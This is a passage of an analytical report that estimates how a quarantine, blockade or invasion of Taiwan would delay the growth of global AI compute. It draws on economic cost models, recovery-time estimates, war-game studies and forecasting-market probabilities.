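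None of this would help much if the factories in Taiwan stopped. Factories elsewhere have slightly less leading-edge capacity than AI chips used in 2025, so AI companies would fall short even if they took all of it from phone and computer makers. They would also struggle to turn the dies from those factories into finished AI chips, because most advanced packaging is in Taiwan too. By contrast, chip makers needed only about a third of the helium left on the market.

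Stockpiles would not fill the gap either. The International Energy Agency released 400 million barrels of oil to soften the effect of the closure, but governments hold no comparable reserve of chips, as Mint points out. A stockpile of AI chips would also lose value quickly because newer chips are so much faster.

The Gulf war is more informative about how long a blocked sea route can stay dangerous. The April ceasefire was supposed to reopen the strait, but eight months later traffic was still well under half of normal, despite US Navy escorts. Insurance for a single transit had reached $64 million, according to a US official cited by International Business Times. In a blockade, Taiwan's chip factories would depend on similar convoys for fuel and chemicals, and those convoys would face a much stronger opponent than Iran.

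Nine months of record chip output are therefore good evidence that AI compute can withstand a distant energy crisis. A forecaster can leave such a crisis out of the central estimate, or subtract a few per cent at most. But the industry's resilience to the closure of Hormuz is not a good reason to lower the estimated damage from a war over Taiwan.

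## Models and war games of a Taiwan conflict

China could cut off Taiwan's chip supply in several ways, with very different consequences. In a quarantine, China's coast guard would stop and inspect some of the ships bound for Taiwan. In a blockade, China's armed forces would turn back nearly all traffic. An invasion might destroy the chip factories or leave them standing but idle.

| Event | What stops first | How long AI chip output would be lost |
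|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Some shipping, as insurance becomes expensive | A few weeks at most, perhaps not at all |
| Blockade | Exports of finished chips, then gas and chemicals | The length of the blockade plus two to six months |
| Invasion, plants intact but idle | Power, engineers and foreign servicing of machines | One year to several |
| Destruction of the plants | Everything at once | Five years or more to replace the full capacity |

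The durations are rough judgments, based on how quickly factories restarted after earlier disasters and how long new ones take to build.

Factories could keep working through a quarantine if enough gas tankers reached Taiwan, and finished chips are light enough to leave by air. Bloomberg Economics thinks Beijing is most likely to apply this kind of pressure, by extending its control over the sea and airspace around Taiwan and the goods that pass through them. According to World Journal's *台海若戰 全球經損逾10兆美元*, Bloomberg's economists consider a full blockade less likely because it would not guarantee control of the island and could easily turn into a war.

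Pressure short of war could also change who gets the chips. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which Chinese military exercises disrupt traffic until TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. TSMC then receives a private offer, financed by a Chinese state fund, for 51 per cent of its shares. If the company accepted, world output of AI compute might hardly change, but China would have a say in who could buy it.

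A full blockade would hurt AI companies before any factory stopped, because finished chips could no longer leave the island. Electricity would fail next, since Taiwan stores only about 11 days of natural gas. Even if the government gave chip makers priority for power, they would run short of imported supplies. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that the company relied on a real-time connection with foreign suppliers for chemicals, spare parts and engineering software (Hunter, 2023, *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions*). Once the ports reopened and the factories restarted, customers would still have to wait for chips while the factories replaced many ruined wafers.

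Factories that survived an invasion would need the same supplies and people willing to work under Chinese control. Yadav and Reason, in *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics*, a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, note that the most advanced lithography machines might not run properly for even a day without skilled staff. They doubt that Taiwan would blow up its own factories, since that would ruin its economy and probably not deter China. They find quiet sabotage of important equipment more credible. They also think an evacuation of key engineers is unlikely, because it would work only if somebody correctly identified which engineers were irreplaceable and those engineers were willing to return if needed.

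The chip plants could be destroyed even if neither side wanted it. Taiwan is small and crowded, and many military targets are close to industrial areas, so Bloomberg's economists expect even precise strikes would probably damage the plants. Some strategists have proposed destroying the plants on purpose. Hunter describes a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal which argued that the threat of losing TSMC's plants would deter Beijing from invading.

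### What the cost models measure

Economists have estimated very large losses from these events. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, based on research from 2022, examines a blockade. The same year, the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned a confidential study of a cut-off, and Jacobs reports the study's estimate for the United States. In 2024 and again in 2026, Bloomberg Economics modelled a war. The Columbian (*Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*) and Insurance Journal (2026) reprinted its work. The Institute for Economics and Peace publishes its own estimates on its website, Vision of Humanity.

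| Estimate | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | Blockade that stops all of Taiwan's trade | Over $2 trillion a year of economic activity at risk |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Loss of Taiwan's chips | US output down 11%, China's down 16% |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | World output down 2.8% in the first year, a cost of $2.7 trillion |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War between the US and China | World output down 10.2% in the first year |
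| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War between the US and China | World output down 9.6% in the first year, a cost of $10.6 trillion |

The two blockade figures measure different things, although they look similar. Rhodium's adds up revenue and trade at risk rather than lost GDP. The largest part is $1.6 trillion in yearly revenue that companies using Taiwanese chips would lose. Rhodium assumes each loss would be proportional to TSMC's share of the companies' chip supply. If TSMC makes 70 per cent of the chipsets in smartphones, for example, Rhodium counts 70 per cent of smartphone revenue as at risk. It then adds $565 billion of other Taiwanese trade and $270 billion of Chinese trade that would lose its bank financing. Revenue includes the cost of parts bought from other firms, so it overstates the loss of output. But Rhodium leaves out sanctions, military damage and knock-on effects on other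 industries, and it calls its total a floor.

The Semiconductor Industry Association has not published the study behind its estimate, so outsiders can't check it. Jacobs gives only the 11 per cent fall in US output, and the figure for China comes from other press accounts. A larger loss for China is plausible, since its factories assemble much of the world's electronics and it receives over half of Taiwan's chip exports, according to Vision of Humanity.

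Bloomberg Economics explained its 2024 method in more detail. One model traces how a chip shortage spreads from the industries that use chips to their suppliers, since a car maker without chips also buys less steel. Another estimates the effect of tariffs and sanctions, and a third the effect of panic in financial markets. The key assumption is that each industry's output falls by the same percentage as its chip supply. Makers of advanced electronics lose 60 per cent of their output in a blockade and 85 per cent in a war, which would also cut off most South Korean chips. Industries that use older chips lose 35 per cent in a blockade and 62 per cent in a war. If every industry that uses these chips stopped completely, world output would fall by 14 per cent instead of 10.2 per cent.

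The 60 per cent figure is close to Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, which Bloomberg's 2026 report puts at 62 per cent, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *حرب الـ10 تريليونات دولار.. الصراع الأمريكي الصيني في تايوان*. That share is well below the nine tenths that other sources give for leading-edge logic, presumably because Bloomberg counts a wider range of chips. AI chips rely on the newest processes and on Taiwanese packaging, so a blockade would probably reduce their output by much more than 60 per cent.

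In Bloomberg's 2026 war scenario, output falls by 40 per cent in Taiwan, 23 per cent in South Korea, 14.7 per cent in Japan, 11 per cent in China and 6.6 per cent in the United States. The American loss is smaller than in the semiconductor association's study, even though Bloomberg adds a trade war and a financial crisis to the chip shortage. The association may have assumed that companies would find it harder to work around missing chips, but this can't be checked without its study.

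None of these models estimates the effect on AI compute. Rhodium mentions TSMC's role in making graphics processors for servers, and Bloomberg's 2026 report mentions AI data centres, but neither calculates how many AI chips the world would lose. The GDP figures don't help much either, because all AI capital spending, which may soon exceed $1 trillion a year, is only about 1 per cent of world output. Losing all of it would account for less than a tenth of Bloomberg's estimated loss.

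The models include financial effects, which an engineer's estimate of lost chips would miss. *Scared Strait*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that markets would react first and that damage to the real economy would emerge more slowly. Bloomberg reports that the largest US technology companies make up more than 30 per cent of the S&P 500 share index, and that TSMC's ten biggest customers are worth up to $14 trillion. These companies pay for most AI data centres. If their share prices collapsed, they might cancel orders for chips and buildings, and output would then take longer to recover even if the factories were undamaged.

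### Twenty months or fifteen years

Estimates of how long the chip industry would take to recover differ even more than the cost estimates. The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

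The essay links to a report for the 20-month figure but does not explain how the report arrived at it. The figure is believable as a measure of TSMC's technological lead. Samsung already makes 3-nanometre chips, though a smaller share of them have worked than of TSMC's, and chip makers usually introduce a new generation of processes every two or three years. But matching TSMC's technology in one factory would not replace its output. If rivals have a tenth of the world's leading-edge capacity, they could match TSMC's best process and still make only a tenth of the chips.

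The 15-year figure comes from a discussion among chip policy specialists. It appears only in the introduction, along with the comparison with the early 2000s, and neither comes with a calculation. One specialist said the industry would be at least a decade behind. The reasons given are more useful than the number. New factories take several years to build, nobody can guarantee that they will produce enough working chips, and TSMC's engineers might not be available to help. Factories in other countries also depend on some Taiwanese inputs.

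These are good reasons to expect a recovery to take much longer than 20 months, but they don't show that world chip production would fall back to the level of the early 2000s. Taiwan makes about a fifth of the world's semiconductors, according to Vision of Humanity, so most production would continue unless factories elsewhere also closed for lack of Taiwanese supplies. Intel and Samsung would still know how to make chips far better than any that existed in 2005.

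If a war destroyed TSMC's Taiwanese factories, five to seven years seems a reasonable rough guess for replacing the lost capacity. Yadav and Reason report that TSMC owns half of all ASML's lithography machines. If the Taiwanese factories had 150 extreme ultraviolet machines and ASML could deliver 50 a year, replacing them would take three years of ASML's entire output, and Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad would need machines too. New factories could be built during that time, but new teams would then need a year or more to reach good yields. Replacement could take longer if the war also damaged factories in Japan or South Korea.

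### Years of compute lost

The calculation below uses the stock-and-flow arithmetic to convert these durations into years of lost compute. It assumes that the installed stock starts at 1 and would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, close to its recent rate. It also assumes that only a tenth of planned AI chip output continues while Taiwan is cut off, in line with the share of leading-edge capacity outside Taiwan.

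In the low case, a blockade stops Taiwan's output for four months, including the time to restart. Construction of new factories continues during the stoppage, and production then returns to the path it was on before the blockade.

In the middle case, a war leaves most factories standing. Bloomberg's economists think such a war would plausibly end after some months because the fighting would be intense and munitions stocks are limited, especially on the American side. Output stays at a tenth of its planned level for a year because of the fighting and the slow return of staff and suppliers. It recovers to the pre-war level in the second year and then grows 2.5-fold a year again, two years behind the original schedule.

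In the high case, the war destroys the plants. Output falls to a tenth of its planned level and then only doubles each year, as companies build factories elsewhere and designers keep improving the chips.

| Case | Behind trend after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Stock after 5 years, as a share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 years | 0.1 years | Under 0.01 years | Over 99% |
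| Middle | 0.8 years | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | 17% |
| High | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 3.1 years | 6% |

The middle and high cases are identical in the first year, so a forecaster could not use early production data to tell which one was happening. Reports on the condition of the factories would be more informative. In the high case, the lag is still growing after five years, because production is growing more slowly than it would have without the war. Even so, the world's compute grows throughout, and after five years it is more than five times what it was at the start of the war.

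The result depends heavily on how much output survives outside Taiwan. AI chips used about 12 per cent of advanced logic production in 2025 and probably need a larger share now. AI companies might therefore cover around half of their needs if they outbid phone and computer makers for all the capacity outside Taiwan. In the high case, if half of planned output survived the first year, compute would be 1.5 years behind after five years.

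That would require enough packaging and memory. Most advanced packaging is done in Taiwan, and a wider war could cut off supplies of high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. If AI chip output stopped for a year while companies built packaging lines elsewhere, then restarted at the low level assumed above, the lag after five years would be 3.7 years. Packaging plants are easier to build than leading-edge chip factories, but AI companies might still have to keep usable dies in storage until the plants were ready. Governments could reduce the damage cheaply by paying for spare packaging capacity before a conflict.

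Wear would add somewhat to these losses. The oldest chips would probably fail or become uneconomic within five years, and they make up a much larger share of the stock when few new ones arrive. Removing all the chips that existed at the start would add about 0.2 years to the lag in the high case.

A short blockade would therefore set back progress in compute by a few months, and the industry would soon make up most of that loss. A war would set it back by about two years if the factories survived and production resumed, and by one and a half to four years if they were destroyed. These estimates cover losses over the first five years and assume that the conflict happens.

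### The Intelligence Rising games

The economic models take a conflict as given, while players in war games decide whether to start one. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about competition to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players usually form four teams, representing the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then choose up to two policy actions and decide which AI research to pursue, and they can keep their choices secret. The game tracks each team's budget and its soft, military and cyber power. A facilitator decides the effects of the actions, often by rolling dice. Dice rolls also help determine whether the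 most advanced AI system is safe.

In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized TSMC's factories, mainly because of compute. Western AI companies then had to rely on the few factories elsewhere, which set them back significantly. China sometimes gained compute by restarting the captured factories. In other games, China blockaded Taiwan's chip exports, which slowed American AI research and provoked a US response.

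The games only weakly support the result that losing Taiwanese chips would slow AI without stopping it, because the facilitators decide how much a blockade slows research. They also assumed that TSMC's second wave of American production would start in 2026 or 2027, and later worried that this was too optimistic. Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025) reports that TSMC has since brought forward its next Arizona plant. The assumption may therefore prove less optimistic than they feared.

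The figure of a third is even weaker evidence of how likely China is to attack Taiwan for its chips. Most of the players were Westerners interested in AI, and many worked in or were training for AI development or governance. They found it easier to play American leaders than Chinese ones. The game also rewards teams for winning a race to powerful AI, and its designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. Under these rules, chips are a much more obvious reason to invade than they may be to officials in Beijing, who cared about Taiwan long before TSMC existed.

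The records are also incomplete. The study was written by three facilitators who had helped design the game. They drew their conclusions partly from memory, and had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. They don't say how many games count as recent. They also exchanged lessons along the way, so one facilitator's view of a plausible outcome could influence the others' games. Another hundred games with similar players and rules would show more precisely how such people play, but would not bring the results any closer to the real probability of a war.

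Games are more useful for finding sequences of events that a forecaster might overlook. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the AI race attacked shortly before its rival could deploy the most advanced system. If that could happen in reality, faster growth in American compute would make an attack more likely, so a Taiwan conflict would not be a purely exogenous shock. A forecaster who predicted fast growth would then also have to assume a higher risk of interruption.

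*Taiwan war timelines* argues nearly the opposite, that China may well attack for reasons other than AI, years before its leaders pay serious attention to advanced AI. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much weight it gives to AI, and Lawfare calls it debatable whether Xi Jinping believes human-level AI is close. The scenario in *Taiwan war timelines* needs fewer assumptions, since China has claimed Taiwan for decades, but both accounts could be true.

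### Who would come out ahead

A conflict could slow AI progress everywhere and still strengthen one country's relative position. The United States would begin with a large lead. If the world's stock of AI compute grows by Epoch AI's estimate of 2.6 times in 2026, it should reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. At current shares, about 36 million of these would be in the United States and 4 to 5 million in China.

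The flow of new chips would probably favour the United States too, at least at first. A tenth of the world's 2026 output would be about 3 million H100-equivalents a year, more than three times what Huawei makes. Much of this capacity belongs to TSMC's Arizona plants, Intel and Samsung. Intel has its own advanced packaging, and Nvidia has agreed to invest $5 billion in the company and work with it on AI chips, as Jacobs reports. Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories in Texas. But Intel has little experience making AI chips for other companies, and the American memory maker Micron has large factories in Taiwan.

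China would lose foreign supplies as well. *Taiwan war timelines* predicts that the United States would stop selling chips to China and act more firmly against smuggling. About a third of the chips that Huawei plans to make in 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Apart from the loss of memory, Chinese chip production would be hard to stop without bombing the factories, although they would have trouble getting spare parts for their foreign machines.

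The American advantage would shrink with time. If a war began at the start of 2027, Chinese output doubled every year from Huawei's 2026 level, and the United States added no chips, China's stock would overtake the American one in 2031. That assumes no American chips wear out, but most would be near the end of their lives by then, so the United States would have perhaps three or four years to expand its own production.

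*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an online essay, is one of the few attempts to model AI compute after an invasion, and its conclusion is less favourable to the United States. It simulates two fictional companies, one American and one Chinese, and assumes that the war cuts the American company's supply of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18. In several runs, the Chinese company catches up by 2028. But the code keeps Chinese production growing fivefold a year, even though the essay states that both countries would have to rely on domestic chips. China has needed Nvidia's chips, TSMC's dies and Korean memory to grow as fast as it has, so the essay greatly overstates China's chances.

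The analyst Claus Aasholm thinks China would become the world's largest chip maker if both Taiwan and South Korea were out of action (Tom's Hardware, *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*). This could well be true of chips in general, since China has many factories for older types, but it would help China less with AI. Yadav and Reason estimate that training a model on older chips could cost up to 10 or 20 times as much. A government might pay that for a few important models, but is unlikely to pay it for a whole industry.

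Capturing TSMC's factories would not solve China's problem quickly either, because the factories would need ASML's engineers, Japanese chemicals and American software, all of which sanctions would probably cut off. Yadav and Reason doubt that governments could keep the sanctions in place for long, given the cost to their own economies. If they are right, the captured factories could become valuable after a few years, although their technology would have fallen behind.

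China might gain the most from a settlement that left the factories working. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests China could blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands, then offer to stop in return for looser export controls or access to TSMC's and ASML's technology. American leaders who saw chips mainly as a commercial product might accept. World compute would then lose at most a few months of growth, while China's share could rise for years.

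## How likely forecasters think the shocks are

A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories could set AI compute back by up to four years, but its effect on a forecast depends on how likely the war is. The People's Republic of China has never tried to land an army on Taiwan's main island, so we can't calculate the odds from past attempts. The available estimates come from forecasting sites, betting markets and surveys of experts.

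On Metaculus, volunteers forecast for points rather than money. In May 2022 a user called casens opened the question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* By November 2025 almost 900 people had answered it, and their forecast was a 10 per cent chance of an invasion before 1 January 2028 (the option labelled "2028").

Bettors on Polymarket, who bet cryptocurrency, thought an invasion by the same date was more likely. They put the probability at 20 per cent in April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, and at 15.5 per cent in mid-June, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026). Traders on Manifold, who bet play money, put the probability of a full-scale invasion before 2030 at 32 per cent in May 2026, according to Manifold's *Will China launch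 a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*

Older forecasts covered a similar range. In 2021, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) estimated a 14 per cent chance that a clash over Taiwan would kill 100 or more people within five years. Those five years have passed without one. Metaculus users put the probability of an invasion by 2030 at 29 per cent in May 2023 and 20 per cent in December 2024. By July 2025 the figure appears to have risen to 30 per cent.

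### Converting to an annual hazard

These forecasts cover different lengths of time, so they are easier to compare as annual hazards. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the chance of getting through *n* years without the event is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times. For an event with probability *P* over *n* years, this gives

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

The superforecasters' 14 per cent over five years corresponds to an *h* of about 3 per cent a year. The same hazard gives 26 per cent over ten years and 36 per cent over fifteen. Doubling and tripling 14 per cent would give 28 and 42 per cent, which is too high because it counts a second clash as if it were the first.

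| Event | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Probability | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clash with 100 or more deaths within five years | Superforecasters | 2021 | 14% | 3% |
| Invasion before 2030 | Metaculus | May 2023 | 29% | 5% |
| Full-scale invasion before 2030 | Metaculus | December 2024 | 20% | 4% |
| Full-scale invasion before 2030 | Metaculus | July 2025 | 30% | 8% |
| Full-scale invasion before 2028 | Metaculus | November 2025 | 10% | 5% |
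| Full-scale invasion before 2030 | Manifold | May 2026 | 32% | 10% |
| Invasion before 2028 | Polymarket | June 2026 | 15.5% | 10% |
| Full-scale blockade before 2030 | Metaculus | November 2025 | 40% | 12% |

The rows are not consistent. A full-scale invasion would almost certainly kill more than 100 people, so a deadly clash should be at least as likely as an invasion, yet the clash has the lowest hazard in the table. Different people made these forecasts in different years.

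A constant hazard is a simplifying assumption that forecasters often don't share. In July 2025 the Metaculus forecast was 30 per cent before 2030 and 41 per cent before 2035, which implies a hazard of about 8 per cent a year up to 2030 but only 3 per cent a year afterwards. Extending the 8 per cent hazard to 2035 would have given 53 per cent, well above the actual forecast of 41 per cent. The conversion is fairly safe for comparing forecasts over similar periods, but risky for extending a short forecast to a much longer period.

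### What counts as an invasion

Metaculus and Manifold both count an invasion only if China deploys at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan to take control of the main island. A blockade that forced Taiwan to surrender without a landing would probably not count, and neither would the capture of Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island close to the Chinese coast. Manifold's traders have asked about both cases, and one complained that the uncertainty made it hard to name a fair price. Polymarket's question is "Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?", without the words "full-scale", so its traders may have had a broader range of attacks in mind.

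Even on one site, forecasts can differ by a factor of three depending on the event chosen. In November 2025, Metaculus users put the chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030 at 40 per cent, and the chance that China would control at least half of Taiwan by then at 13 per cent. The blockade forecast matters more for AI compute, since a blockade would stop chip exports whether or not China won. But it is less reliable than the invasion forecast, because only 90 people contributed to it.

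Lesser forms of pressure can fall outside all these questions. Polymarket's *Will China blockade Taiwan by June 30?* stood at 3 per cent in May 2026. It excluded customs delays, incidents confined to small islands, voluntary rerouting by shipping companies, and the inspection of a single ship unless it was part of a pattern that denied access. A quarantine might therefore count as neither a blockade nor an invasion, although Bloomberg's economists consider this kind of pressure the most likely.

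Surveys of experts have a different problem, because the share of experts who call an event probable can differ from the probability they would give it. CSIS polled 64 specialists in August and September 2022, most of them former US officials or government analysts. McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, reports that only 10 per cent of them thought a Chinese invasion "probable" this decade. But if all 64 had put the chance at 40 per cent, none of them should have called it probable.

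### What US officials expect

US intelligence agencies said in March 2026 that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. Plans can change, so this assessment doesn't contradict a forecast of 10 per cent. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, also points out that the unclassified assessment deals only with an invasion.

US officials had worried about 2027 because they believed Xi Jinping had told his armed forces to be ready to take Taiwan by then. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, says that by October they considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. One reason is Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which has left only Xi and one other active member on the seven-seat commission that runs the armed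 forces. Another is that Beijing wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government.

The same officials expect the risk to grow in 2028 if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins again. If they are right, the risk is lower than average in 2027 and higher afterwards, the reverse of the pattern in the Metaculus forecast of July 2025. A quiet 2027 would then be little reason to expect that compute in 2030 will be unaffected.

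The market prices above all predate this report, and the time that has passed since then lowers the probability of any event with a fixed deadline. At a constant hazard, Polymarket's 15.5 per cent in mid-June would have fallen to about 11 per cent by early December even if traders' views about China had not changed.

### A severe pandemic

A common estimate of the chance of a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza is about 1 per cent a year, which implies 4 per cent over four years and 10 per cent over ten. This roughly matches the record of one such pandemic in a little over a century. One event is very little data, so a standard 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from about 0.02 to 5 per cent a year.

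A pandemic's effect on chip production is harder to estimate than its probability. Covid-19 barely interrupted the large chip factories, but the 1918 virus killed an unusually large number of young adults, and a similar disease could keep engineers away from factories for months. Forecasters who use the probability of a pandemic like 1918's therefore shouldn't assume it would disrupt chip production as little as Covid-19 did.

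### How far to trust the numbers

People who forecast a Taiwan war can't learn from daily outcomes as weather forecasters do, because every deadline so far has passed without a war. A good record on other questions is some evidence of skill, but most of those questions cover shorter periods and more ordinary events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the idea of superforecasters, found that experts' accuracy in forecasting politics fell towards chance at around five years ahead.

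Individual forecasts also vary widely. A comment on Manifold's page quotes a 2025 forecast by Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, of 43 per cent for an attempted invasion by 2030. That figure is an average of individual forecasts ranging from 20 to 70 per cent.

Long horizons weaken the incentive to forecast accurately. The last part of the Metaculus question closes in 2035, so users may wait years to learn how well they did. On Polymarket, the long wait ties up traders' money. In June 2026 a bet against an invasion cost 84.5 cents and would pay a dollar after eighteen months if there was no invasion. A trader who thought the true probability of an invasion was 9 per cent would expect to earn only about 5 per cent a year, so he might well leave the price of a bet on an invasion at 15.5 cents.

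The amounts traded suggest that many people feel this way. By May 2026 they had bet nearly $26 million on an invasion during 2026, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026). By mid-June they had bet less than $1 million on the contract for the end of 2027.

The 2026 contract fell from 13 per cent in early January (Asianet Newsable, *A New Crypto Wallet Is Wagering Big On A China–Taiwan Conflict*, 2026) to 7 per cent in May. If the monthly risk had stayed constant, the price would have fallen to about 9 per cent, so the shorter time remaining would account for most of the drop. Very short contracts are even less informative. Polymarket's 3 per cent for a blockade by the end of June would convert to between 17 and 31 per cent a year, but the profit from correcting a 3-cent price is so small that few traders would bother.

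A betting market can in principle reveal what insiders know. US authorities arrested an army sergeant in 2026 for allegedly using secret information to bet on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But China and Taiwan ban such betting, so many of the people closest to the conflict cannot legally bet.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the most useful recent test of such forecasts. The US government warned of an attack months in advance, and satellite photographs showed the troops. But forecasters on Metaculus gave an invasion roughly even odds or less for most of the build-up, and moved clearly above 50% only in February 2022, the month it happened. French intelligence had the same evidence and got it wrong. The head of the French armed forces said afterwards that his services had expected the monstrous cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia.

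US intelligence was right about that invasion, which is a reason to take its view of 2027 seriously. An army large enough to take Taiwan would also be hard to assemble in secret. But the warning would probably come only months ahead, too late to inform a forecast of compute in 2030. A blockade might come with even less warning. In *Taiwan war timelines*, Baram Sosis notes that China's frequent exercises around the island could let it switch to a blockade quickly.

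A 3 to 8 per cent chance of a full-scale invasion each year seems reasonable for the next few years, with 2027 near the lower end. That implies an 11 to 28 per cent chance over four years. The higher market prices deserve less weight, because one of the two markets uses play money and the other gives sceptics little reason to bet. A blockade is probably more likely than an invasion, but the estimate of 12 per cent a year comes from too few forecasters to be more than a rough guess.

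### AI as a reason to attack

So far the hazard has depended on Chinese politics and military readiness, but AI might change it. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an essay in a technology newsletter, argues that if only the United States had AI powerful enough to give it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to disable TSMC. China could do this with missiles, without landing troops. The essay therefore argues that China should depend on Taiwanese factories as much as the United States does. It supports selling Nvidia's chips to China and even letting Huawei order from TSMC again, while banning sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories.

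Timing is a weak point in this argument. A strike on TSMC would not affect the chips already installed in American data centres, about eight times China's stock. If those chips were enough for a decisive advantage, the strike would come too late. China would have to attack earlier, while the advantage was still speculative, and accept a probable war with the United States. It would also lose the supplies its electronics factories need from Taiwan.

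Beijing doesn't seem desperate for compute either. In 2025 and 2026 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying H20 and H200 chips that Washington was willing to let them buy. A government that saw the AI race as a matter of survival would more likely have bought every chip it could get. However, the same policy builds up China's own chip industry, so losing TSMC later would hurt China less.

China could also try to capture the factories and run them, as it did in some of the Intelligence Rising games, but it would need foreign suppliers to cooperate.

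### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese believe that their chip industry makes an attack less likely, an idea known as the silicon shield. On this view, China would not risk destroying factories that its own economy depends on, and the United States would defend them because its economy depends on them too.

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, think the shield is real but lies mostly outside Taiwan. They argue that TSMC's factories would be worthless to an invader because they depend on foreign machines, chemicals and software. If TSMC could make chips using only Taiwanese inputs, an invasion would be tempting, because China could seize the factories and jump to the front of the industry. They contrast this with oil or farmland, which a conqueror can use without the previous owner's suppliers. Russia's trade with Europe did not prevent its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia later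 found other buyers for much of its energy.

This reasoning explains why China would gain little from capturing TSMC, but that would deter only a government that wants the factories, and Chinese leaders present unification as a matter of sovereignty. The factories' dependence on foreign suppliers also doesn't protect them from a missile strike meant to keep their chips from the United States. The French misjudgment of 2022 suggests, too, that the prospect of heavy losses may not be enough to prevent an attack.

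Export controls may also weaken the shield. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that dependence on trade discourages war only as long as leaders expect the trade to continue. If they expect to lose it, dependence can become a motive for war. The United States has cut China off from most of the best AI chips that Taiwan makes, and The Straits Times' column on the chip trade suggests that China may now have less to lose from disrupting the American supply. China still receives more than half of Taiwan's chip exports, so the shield remains, but it protects Taiwan less if the newest AI chips go almost entirely to the United States.

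### A war about something else

Baram Sosis thinks China could invade Taiwan for reasons other than AI. He points to preparations that make sense without it, such as invasion barges modelled on the floating harbours of the Normandy landings and exercises that use civilian ferries to carry troops. Xi was 72 when Sosis wrote and may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime. China's leaders may also fear that slower growth and an ageing population will weaken the country relative to the United States, which would give them a reason to act sooner.

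Sosis says he is neither a China expert nor an experienced forecaster. Manifold at the time gave a 22 per cent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027, which he considered a bit high and had bet against. His main point, which does not depend on that number, is that the longer very advanced AI takes to develop, the more time there is for a war to come first. At 3 per cent a year, the chance of a war coming first is 11 per cent if such AI is four years away and 26 per cent if it is ten.

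The US officials in the October report partly support his view. They tied the timing of a possible invasion to the state of China's armed forces and to elections in Taiwan and perhaps the United States. They did not cite AI or chips as reasons. Officials can misread Beijing, and these factors explain when China might attack better than they explain why. Still, most of today's risk probably comes from the old dispute over Taiwan's status.

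### A hazard that rises with the trend

If AI does add to the hazard, the chance of an interruption is not independent of the growth of compute. Suppose the hazard starts at 3 per cent a year and rises by one percentage point each year as the American lead grows. The chance of a war within five years is then 23 per cent, compared with 14 per cent if the hazard stayed at 3 per cent. If slower American growth halved the yearly rise, the chance would be 18 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much the hazard depends on AI.

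The American lead matters more here than total compute. If Chinese and American compute grew at the same rate, the world total could rise just as fast without giving China a new reason to strike. Faster growth could lower the risk of an attack if it made China more dependent on Taiwanese chips, as the silicon shield implies. Export controls widen the American lead, which strengthens the motive for an attack, but they also slow the growth of Chinese AI, which might otherwise give Beijing more confidence that it could win a war.

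The published odds cover invasions for any reason, so they already include any war over AI that forecasters thought possible. Adding a separate allowance for AI would count part of the risk twice. The allowance is justified only in a scenario where AI advances much faster, or the American lead grows much larger, than those forecasters expected.

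## Whether a compute forecast should state shock probabilities

A forecaster may accept that the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is 3 to 8 per cent a year and still not know how to use that number in a compute forecast. Many publish a conditional forecast, which holds only if no such event happens. Others widen their error band to match the errors of earlier forecasts, and trust the wider band to cover shocks too. A few give the shock its own probability and size.

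### Forecasts that leave shocks out

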